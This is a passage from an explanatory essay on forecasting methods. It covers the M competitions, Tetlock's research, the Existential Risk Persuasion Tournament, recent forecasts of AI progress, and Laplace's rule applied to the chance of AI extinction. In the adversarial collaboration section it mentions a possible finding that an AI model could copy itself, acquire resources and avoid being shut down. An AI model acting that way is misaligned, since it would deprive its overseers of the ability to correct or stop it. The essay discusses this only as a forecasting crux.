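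| M1, 1982 | 1,001 | No single winner | No significant overall difference between the best methods and smoothing |
| M3, 2000 | 3,003 | Theta | About 1 percentage point less error than Box–Jenkins |
| M4, 2018 | 100,000 | Hybrid of smoothing and a neural network | 9.4% less error than an average of simple methods |
| M5, 2020 | 42,840 | Average of machine learning models | 22.4% less error than the best smoothing benchmark |

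Even in 1982 the result varied with the data. Methods that also tracked a trend ranked significantly better than plain smoothing on yearly figures and on figures for whole economies, but worse on monthly figures and on figures for single firms. A single firm's figures fluctuate more than an economy's, so a method that looks for a trend in them is more likely to find one that isn't there.

Theta, the method that won the M3 competition, looked elaborate but had hardly any parameters. According to *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, its inventors described it in a highly complicated and confusing way. Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah later worked out that it amounts to exponential smoothing with a constant drift added. Neural networks, which did have many parameters, were still losing. Green and Armstrong put one entry's error at 3.4% more than that of a smoothing method with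 a fading trend. Each series had between 14 and 126 values, which isn't much to train a neural network on.

M4 broke the pattern. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. Each series still had its own smoothing parameters, but the network learned from many series at once, which can reduce the variance of its estimates if the series behave alike. A single series of 100 values is too little data to learn thousands of weights, but thousands of such series may be enough. Makridakis and Petropoulos count sixteen methods that beat the benchmark, by 4.5% on average. All six entries that used machine learning without a statistical component lost to the benchmark.

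Two years later, elaborate models did well in a contest to forecast 28 days of sales at Walmart, described in *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020). The teams had up to 58 million daily sales figures, covering 3,049 products in ten stores over 1,913 days, along with prices, promotions and holidays. The series were closely related, since people in different stores buy the same products and shop more on the same days. The winning team averaged several models built from decision trees, and most of the other leading teams used the same software.

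So elaborate models win when there is plenty of related data, but the M5 results also show how hard it is to benefit from this. Of the 5,507 teams, only 415, or 7.5%, beat the smoothing benchmark, and more than half did worse than a forecast that sales would stay where they were. Each team could submit several sets of forecasts but had to choose one to be scored, and many didn't choose their best. If every team had, 672 would have beaten the benchmark. The machine learning entry that won by 22.4% was the best of 5,507 attempts, and nobody could have picked it out beforehand just by noting that it was elaborate.

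The gains also depended on what the teams were forecasting. For Walmart's total sales, the top 50 teams averaged 40% less error than the benchmark. For individual products, the gain was about 3%. Makridakis and colleagues explain that trends and seasons dominate the totals, while sales of a single product are erratic and often zero. Most of the error at product level was therefore noise, which a more detailed model cannot remove. The runner-up was the best of the top 50 at several of the higher levels of aggregation and almost the worst for individual products.

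Technology companies have since extended the idea of learning from many series at once. Amazon's Chronos, for example, is a neural network trained on a large collection of time series, so it can forecast a new series without further training. Its developers reported in 2024 that on 27 data sets not used in its training, it did about as well as models trained specifically on those data sets. Chronos relies on patterns learned from other series, which is useful if the new series resembles them.

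### When the past stops applying

Weather forecasting is an even clearer success for detail. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, has about 37 million parameters, fitted to nearly four decades of global weather records. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, gives it a forecast lead of 6.5 days, against 5.2 for the traditional method. The traditional method simulates the physics of the atmosphere, so this comparison is between two elaborate models. Still, it shows that a forecaster can fit millions of parameters if there are enough data and the underlying process stays the same. The physics of the atmosphere is the same now as it was in 1980, and forecasters can check their predictions against new outcomes every day.

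Few processes stay the same. Hospitals change their treatments, lenders change their rules, and criminals change their methods when they start getting caught. This is called structural change, and more data from before the change can't correct for it. Suppose the process in the invented example changes, raising the detailed model's bias from 1 to 4 while the simple model's stays at 3. With ten times the data, the detailed model's error is now 16 + 1.6 = 17.6, and the simple model's is still 9.1. The extra data make the detailed model more precise about the old process but don't reduce the bias caused by the change.

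A change could just as well hurt the simple model more, for instance if that model relied on the one relationship that stopped holding. So we need to look at what has happened in practice.

Lukas argues that simple models generally do better under these conditions. He scored 15 fields on five features, including stability and the amount of data available, and classed ten as shifting and five as stable. He then used published results and three analyses of his own to compare how well simple and complex models predicted data from a later period or a different group of people. The simple model did better in eight of the ten shifting fields, and the complex model did better in all five stable ones.

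The eight wins depend on an unusual scoring rule. In the shifting fields, Lukas generally gives the win to the model whose performance drops less from its training data to the new data, even if the other model is more accurate on the new data. The table shows his winners alongside the more accurate models. Most of the scores are the kind used for the offender tools, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but those for shares are returns relative to risk.

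| Field | Simple model | Complex model | More accurate on new data | Lukas's winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.716 | 0.740 | Complex | Simple |
| Readmission to hospital | 0.68 | 0.65 | Simple | Simple |
| Sepsis | 0.74 | 0.63 | Simple | Simple |
| Loan defaults | 0.674 | 0.671 | Simple, barely | Simple |
| Reoffending | 0.65 | 0.65 | Tie | Simple |
| Income | 0.80 | 0.88 | Complex | Complex |
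| Share portfolios | 0.89 | 0.54 | Simple | Simple |
| Cancer gene tests | 0.69 | 0.62 | Simple | Simple |
| Economic forecasts | 0.82 | 0.78 | Simple | Simple |
| Psychiatric deterioration | 0.71 | 0.73 | Complex | Complex |

The simple model was more accurate in six of the ten comparisons, equally accurate in one and less accurate in three. This still favours simplicity, but the evidence is weak because the sample is so small.

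The intensive care case shows the rule's effect. Lukas trained two models on patients from 2008 to 2014 and tested them on later patients. A regression using nine facts scored 0.733 on its training data, then 0.716 for 2015–16 and 0.739 for 2017–19. A neural network scored 0.954 on its training data, then 0.740 and 0.760. The network had plainly memorised many of its training cases, so its training score greatly overstated how well it would do on later patients, but it still outscored the regression in both later periods. On these figures, a hospital trying to identify which of its current patients were in danger should have used the network.

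Taken literally, the rule would favour a useless model that gave every patient the same risk, because it would score 0.5 on both the old and the new data and so never get worse. Stability does matter if people expect a model to keep matching its training score, but they can avoid that mistake by testing the model on later data.

The scoring is also partly circular. Models getting worse over time is one of the five features used to classify a field as shifting, and it is also what counts against a complex model. Lukas calls the exercise exploratory, and it's best to treat it that way. His practical advice is sounder than his scoring. He suggests training a simple model and a complex one, testing both on data from changed conditions, and adopting the complex one only if it is clearly more accurate there.

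The share portfolios are the strongest case for simplicity in the table. An investor who follows the textbook method estimates each share's average return, how much it fluctuates, and how it moves with every other share, then calculates the best mix. With 25 shares, that requires 25 averages, 25 measures of fluctuation and 300 correlations, or 350 estimates in all. The simple alternative is to put the same amount of money in each share, which requires no estimates. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal calculated that, with 25 assets, the textbook method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform the simple one, and no stock market stays the same for that long.

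In 2024, Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou reported a surprising "virtue of complexity". They forecast the monthly return of the US stock market with models of increasing size, and the results improved up to 12,000 parameters, even though each model was fitted to only 12 months of data. The fitting method pulled all the weights strongly towards zero, so the approximation given earlier, which suggests that such models would fail, does not apply because it assumes that the weights are free to take any value.

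Critics doubt that the large models learned anything complicated. Stefan Nagel showed in 2025 that with so few months to learn from, the forecast is a weighted average of the last 12 months' returns, with the most weight on recent months. The 12,000 parameters reproduced a version of momentum trading, which means buying what has recently gone up. Daniel Buncic, also in 2025, attributed the apparent benefit of size to particular modelling choices, such as leaving out the constant term. If they are right, the models were an elaborate way of making a simple forecast, rather like Theta. Either way, variance depends only on the number of parameters that are free to follow the data, which can differ greatly from the number in the model's description.

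### A rule of thumb

All this suggests dividing the number of usable cases by the number of free parameters.

Usable cases are outcomes of the kind being forecast, recorded since the process last changed in an important way. In Lukas's intensive care example, a hospital that records 7,000 suitable stays a year, and whose practices stay much the same for about three years, has 21,000 usable cases, however far back its archives go. He puts the useful life of fraud data at less than a year. Free parameters are numbers that somebody set by looking at those cases, including any they tried and dropped. Weights fixed in advance, such as equal weights, don't count.

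Statisticians often ask for at least 10 to 20 cases per fitted weight. Lukas treats fewer than 100 per weight as scarce, to leave a margin for changing conditions, and more than 1,000 as plentiful. These thresholds are rough, but they sort the examples fairly well. The television equation with all three facts had four parameters, counting the constant, so it had about eight cases per parameter. The one-fact equation had 17 per parameter. The election index would have had fewer than one case per weight if Graefe had tried to fit its weights. Burgess, with 3,000 parolees and 21 factors, had more than 140 cases per factor, so he could probably have improved on his plain tally by weighting the factors.

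With fewer than about ten cases per parameter, a forecaster should use equal weights, take the weights from an independent source, or drop some of the facts. With hundreds of cases and a stable process, more detail will often improve the forecast. In between, or when the process is changing, the forecaster has to build both a simple model and a detailed one and see which is more accurate on the most recent data. Large neural networks need the same test because their free parameters can't easily be counted.

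There are no usable cases of AI catastrophe, so data on outcomes can't support even one fitted weight. Modellers ask experts for the numbers instead. These estimates still have variance, because a different panel would have given different numbers, and in a model with a hundred parameters, the panels could differ on every one.

Some parts of a risk model have more data behind them than others. In the model of a criminal group attacking a power company, the modeller may have thousands of recorded break-in attempts from which to estimate how often attackers get past a given defence. With that much data, it makes sense to distinguish between kinds of company and kinds of attack. But there may be only a handful of studies of how much AI helps the attackers, each testing an AI model that its developer has since replaced. A single wide range would describe what is known about AI's effect more fairly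 than ten narrower estimates, which would make the risk model look more thorough without adding any information.

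## Testing forecasters against no change and straight-line trends

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing whether people who study politics and economics for a living could forecast better than simple baselines. He continued for almost twenty years and published the results in 2005 in the book *Expert Political Judgment*.

### Experts, chimpanzees and trend lines

Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's notes on Tetlock's book, describes the design. Each question had three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose ground, hold its position or gain strength at the next election, or economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination.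 Calibration is high when events happen about as often as the expert predicts, so that, for example, about a tenth of the events called 10% likely come true. Discrimination is high when the expert gives large probabilities to things that happen and small ones to things that don't.

The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience, but they barely did better than someone who gave every outcome one chance in three. They were no more accurate when they had more experience or were answering questions about their own field. Crude extrapolation of recent figures beat the experts. According to Cato Unbound, an online journal that discussed the study, formal statistical models beat the experts, the equal-odds guesses and the crude extrapolations.

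The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts. The questions were difficult and the three outcomes were all plausible, which favours random guessing. There were no easy questions, such as whether next year's growth would be a million per cent, which experts would answer better than chance. This is a good objection, but it only defends the experts against the comparison with random guessing. Collins replies in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the proper standard is simple extrapolation, and that the experts did badly against it.

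The way experts thought did separate the better ones from the worse. Tetlock called some of them hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and others foxes, who piece together many small and often conflicting bits of information. *Book Review* (2016), an essay on Tetlock's later work, gives the example of a hedgehog economist who believes that government intervention is always bad and so predicts that every intervention will fail. Foxes did a little better than the chimpanzee, while hedgehogs did worse.

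Tetlock's results are hard to cite in favour of simple arguments, because a trend line and a hedgehog's theory both rest on one premise, yet the trend lines beat the experts and the hedgehogs came last. The trend line's premise is about the particular quantity being forecast, and the forecast changes whenever new data arrive, whereas the hedgehog's premise is a general principle that new data barely affect. Collins reports that when events surprised the hedgehogs, they moved their beliefs only 19% as far as the rules of probability required, compared with 59% for the foxes, and that in some exercises the hedgehogs moved the wrong way.

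So Tetlock's results support using baselines, but not deducing a forecast from a single principle, whether that principle is "a more intelligent species always displaces a less intelligent one" or "people have always expected doom from new machines". It's hard to know how much of the hedgehogs' errors came from having one idea and how much from being too sure of it. A forecaster who uses a short argument to arrive at a probability of 10%, and can say what evidence would change that number, has at least avoided being too sure.

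Hedgehogs also made the boldest predictions. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising a talk by Tetlock, mentions a Dow Jones index of 36,000, a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing nations, none of which had happened. Avoiding predictions like these improves a forecaster's average score in ordinary decades, but it would also lead the forecaster to miss a real catastrophe. We can't tell from a twenty-year sample without a catastrophe how much that would matter.

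Tetlock next looked for people who could do better. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes a programme that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, launched in 2011 to develop accurate forecasting systems. Tetlock's team entered it as the Good Judgment Project. *Two directions for research on forecasting* describes the team's method, which was to pick out the most accurate of several thousand volunteers, train them to think in probabilities, and put them in teams. These volunteers became the superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for their combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters, so their error was about a quarter lower. Forecasting skill therefore exists, at least on the kind of questions used in the project.

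### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock later helped to found the Forecasting Research Institute, which he runs with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg. From June to October 2022, the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources. These questions were much less familiar to the superforecasters than their usual ones. The organisers wanted to know what each group believed and whether either could persuade the other.

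*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages of the tournament. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate, and everybody submitted final individual forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations, and for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will say. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalls that the team spent about six months on definitions.

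For example, AI "extinction" meant AI reducing the human population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the median forecasts reported by Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute. The experts' column includes only the 30 or so who specialised in AI.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
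|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

The ratio falls as the date moves further away, which suggests that the two groups disagreed about timing as well as about danger.

The written arguments were familiar. Forecasters who gave low estimates thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Those who gave high estimates pointed out that an AI might improve itself until it found a way, and that it might need to succeed only once. After four months, hardly anyone had changed their estimate.

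Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm their views. That would explain why they didn't learn from each other, as people calmly weighing faint clues about the distant future should have, particularly on questions whose outcomes would come too late to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

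One participant who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* remembered waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Others thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss anything so complicated. More than half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were therefore not a random sample of people who know about AI.

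It is also unclear how precisely anyone can report a very small probability. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when respondents gave odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. The tournament's participants were more used to probabilities, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but nobody had measured it. Karger says in the interview that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events.

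Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, pointed towards low risk. The median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (five people). Hadshar warns against reading much into this. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts' answers, and the superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasting with each other for years. Hadshar also lists a higher estimate of 1.9% from Metaculus, a respected public forecasting platform.

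### The first 38 answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how all the participants did.

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual in either group was less accurate than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median was more accurate than predicting no change, but no such evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

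The median helps because individual errors partly cancel, though errors that everyone shares remain. Errors cancel in a similar way when many people bet on the same event. *The copier line* uses forecasts from 572 entries in ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of human and AI forecasters. Among the entries with at least 50 resolved questions, none reliably beat copying the price from a prediction market.

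The Institute points to the mix of questions to explain why such crude rules did so well against people who had spent months on the subject. A different mix could have produced a different winner. Many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. On these, a rule of always forecasting 0% gets a perfect score, and a forecast of 2% gets a slightly worse one even if 2% was exactly right. Many other questions concerned quantities that change slowly, such as large parts of the energy system, where last year's trend is usually a good guide to this year's figure.

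The AI questions show this. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
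| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and a forecast of no change would have been even further out.

The same people who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters and experts had forecast $4.50 and $3.50 respectively. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. That may be part of why the two groups were similarly accurate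 overall. It also means it isn't safe to assume that experts generally underestimate technology or that they generally overestimate it.

Someone who shares the experts' worries about AI might still argue that the experts have earned more trust on this subject, because they gave the four outcomes in the table between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were four independent tests, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so a group that was wrong about that would be wrong about all of them. Together they are probably stronger evidence than a single question would be, but much weaker than 65 to 1.

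It is also evidence about the speed of AI progress, which is only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, AI that could fully substitute for human labour, arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that under this assumption the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So even if both groups agreed on that timing, the superforecasters' estimate would still be a sixth of the experts'.

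The organisers most wanted to know whether the people who did well on the early questions held a particular view of the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. With only 38 questions and little difference in skill between the groups, a modest link could have gone undetected. Still, nobody can currently use the tournament's results to claim that accurate forecasters favour either higher or lower estimates of risk.

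### Forecasts of AI since 2025

The Institute now asks about AI much more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Actual results have already passed some of its forecasts.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of fifteen problems, so the score was a coarse measure.

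Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. At the time, AI could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 from the superforecasters. Before the survey closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours.

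A group with more alarming views did better. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited forecasts for 2025, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes most of them as fairly junior people with some experience in AI. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The table compares their median forecasts with the starting figures, which are also the forecasts of no change. For the programming and mathematics tests, the starting figures are the higher scores that OpenAI's o3 model achieved while the survey was being prepared.

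| Question | No change | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a strong human scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
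| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did better than "no change" on the first six questions, where the figures were moving fast, but did worse than it on the last. On revenue, even the trend gave too low a forecast. Many respondents multiplied revenue by two or three, in line with past growth, but it grew almost fivefold from its true level at the end of 2024.

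They also forecast OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were, which bear more directly on risk than test scores do. They correctly thought it more likely than not that the ratings for cyberattacks and for acting autonomously would rise from low to medium. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, and it did. Again, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later.

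In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts did somewhat better, and AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

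Todd describes two mistakes he made with trend lines. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster rate continued. He had also thought about test scores on the wrong scale. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a straight line through the raw percentages will be much too flat.

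A forecaster who assumes that a trend will continue still has to choose which years to use and what scale to measure on, so two people who both extrapolate can get very different answers. Tournament organisers avoid this problem by fixing the extrapolation rule in advance.

Although a forecast of "no change" was badly wrong for the technology, it was very accurate for the economy. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026, and there had been none.

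The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences took a survey that included a question on when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. Bazir reports in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* that the expert panel later gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

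Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. That November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), published by Understanding AI, reports that he found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The researchers' median forecast for such a result was thirty years, but it took less than two.

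Neither baseline would have done better, because AI had solved no Millennium problems by 2024, and both "no change" and a straight line through zeros predict that it never will. A forecaster needed another quantity that was already changing, such as the FrontierMath score, and a reason to think it was connected to solving Millennium problems. Todd had the score but doubted the connection, because he thought that finding new ideas might be much harder than solving problems with known answers. His theory was sensible, but it led him to discount a trend that was a valid warning.

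The same difficulty affects forecasts of catastrophe. AI takeovers have killed no one in any year so far, and extending that record of zero deaths provides very little information about what more capable systems will do.

### Why scores cannot settle the extinction forecasts

Suppose that the true chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 3%, the experts' median, and that a forecaster says 0.38%, like the superforecasters. By the identity given earlier, the forecaster's expected Brier score is worse than the best possible by

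(0.03 − 0.0038)² ≈ 0.0007

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of landing heads loses 0.01 more, on average, than one who says 50%. That is about fifteen times the penalty for forecasting a 3% chance of extinction when the true chance is 0.38%. Yet a government would have good reason to treat a 3% chance of extinction very differently from a 0.38% one.

If the true probability of extinction is 3%, the actual score would usually favour the less accurate forecaster. There is a 97% chance that extinction does not happen, in which case the forecaster who said 0.38% scores 0.00001 and the one who said 3% scores 0.0009 (lower scores are better). In the other 3% of cases the ranking would be correct, but fewer than 5,000 people would be alive.

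More questions of the same kind would help show which forecaster is more accurate, but only slowly, and no such series exists for human extinction. For example, one forecaster might give 3% and another 0.38% for each of 38 independent dangers whose true chance is 3%. There is a 31% chance (0.97³⁸) that none of the dangers happens, and in that case the less accurate forecaster still gets the better total score.

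Forecasters can instead be scored on nearer-term questions, as the tournament did, if skill on those questions carries over to longer-term ones. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The answer will be evidence of who understands the pace of AI, but someone who is right about the pace could still be wrong about the danger.

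Better forecasters would face the same problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. He thinks the next task is to find out how quickly their performance declines on other types of question. Even an AI with an excellent record on elections would, like human forecasters, have no outcomes against which to test its estimates of the chance of extinction.

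### What would change the participants' minds

After the tournament, the Institute ran a smaller, more intensive experiment. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to find out why. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recruited through recommendations from the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

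At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the discussions were not the reason. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The median sceptic had put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant 31.

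The organisers asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. They concentrated on questions that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent group such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would become less worried if there were no such finding by 2030, because several years of progress would have passed without this danger appearing.

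But the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate only from 0.1% to about 0.09% if it did not occur. One of the strongest cruxes was expected to close about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or a little over one percentage point. Forecasts of economic growth and most measures of AI ability, which people argue about constantly, mattered even less. Both groups reasonably expected to learn a good deal from whether their peers changed their minds, but this is little help if nobody does.

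The two sides' headline forecasts differed, but some of their other forecasts were close. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in almost all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, a collapse in population and very low human wellbeing. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

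Much of the disagreement was about how fast the world can change, and each side relied on something close to a baseline. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrived. For example, when humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out. After eight weeks of discussion, the two groups had not agreed on how to choose between these starting points.

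## Setting a starting probability for an event that has never happened

AI has never wiped out humanity, so a forecaster who divides the number of past cases by the number of opportunities gets zero. That can't be a sensible forecast, because every kind of disaster was unprecedented until it first happened. The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew, then lost one on its 25th flight, in January 1986. Forecasters need a rule that gives such events a probability above zero and lowers it the longer they go without happening.

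### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out such a rule in the 18th century. Suppose an event has some fixed chance p of happening in each trial, and a forecaster who knows nothing else treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of n trials in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long uneventful record counts against large values of p. If the forecaster weights each value by how well it fits the record, the average is

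∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If the event has happened s times, the same reasoning gives (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the frequency a forecaster would get after adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without it.

Many statisticians prefer a variant named after Harold Jeffreys, which puts more of the initial weight on values of p near 0 and 1. It adds half an event and half a non-event to the record, so an event that has never happened gets a probability of 0.5/(n + 1).

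Electronic computers have existed for about 80 years without causing human extinction. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/82, or 1.2%, for next year, and Jeffreys's rule gives 0.5/81, or 0.6%. For a longer period, the forecaster multiplies the probabilities that each year passes without the event, which rise slightly as the record grows. Under Laplace's rule, most of the terms cancel, so after n years without the event, the probability of m more such years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For 25 more years, this is 81/106, so the probability of extinction is 24%. Jeffreys's rule gives about 13%.

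Forecasters can't use the data to choose between these two answers. The denominator comes from the record, but when the event has never happened, the numerator is just the imaginary event that the forecaster added before looking at the record. A third rule for expressing ignorance adds no imaginary events, so it gives zero again.

Laplace's rule also gives a probability of 24% to anything else that computers have failed to do in 80 years. For five mutually exclusive ways for computers to end human history, the probabilities add up to 118%, which is impossible. A version of the rule for k possible outcomes, 1/(n + k), avoids this, but its answer depends on how many outcomes the forecaster chooses to distinguish. Laplace understood that his rule was for people who know only the count. When he applied it to the sunrise, he added that anyone who knew why the sun rises should be far more confident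 that it will rise again.

### Choosing what counts as a trial

The estimate depends heavily on the date from which the forecaster starts counting, but hardly at all on the unit of time. If each day is a trial instead of each year, the chance for the next 25 years is still 24%.

| Start of the record | Years without extinction | Chance in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| First modern humans | 300,000 | 0.008% |
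| First electronic computers | 80 | 24% |
| Release of the chatbot ChatGPT | 4 | 83% |

Laplace's rule can also be applied to trials other than periods of time. Someone who lists 20 dangerous technologies, none of which has caused extinction, gets a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, that the next one will. Someone else might treat each unit of AI computation as a trial. If the amount of computation doubles every year, next year's total will be about as large as the total for all previous years combined, and the rule gives a probability of about 50% for next year alone.

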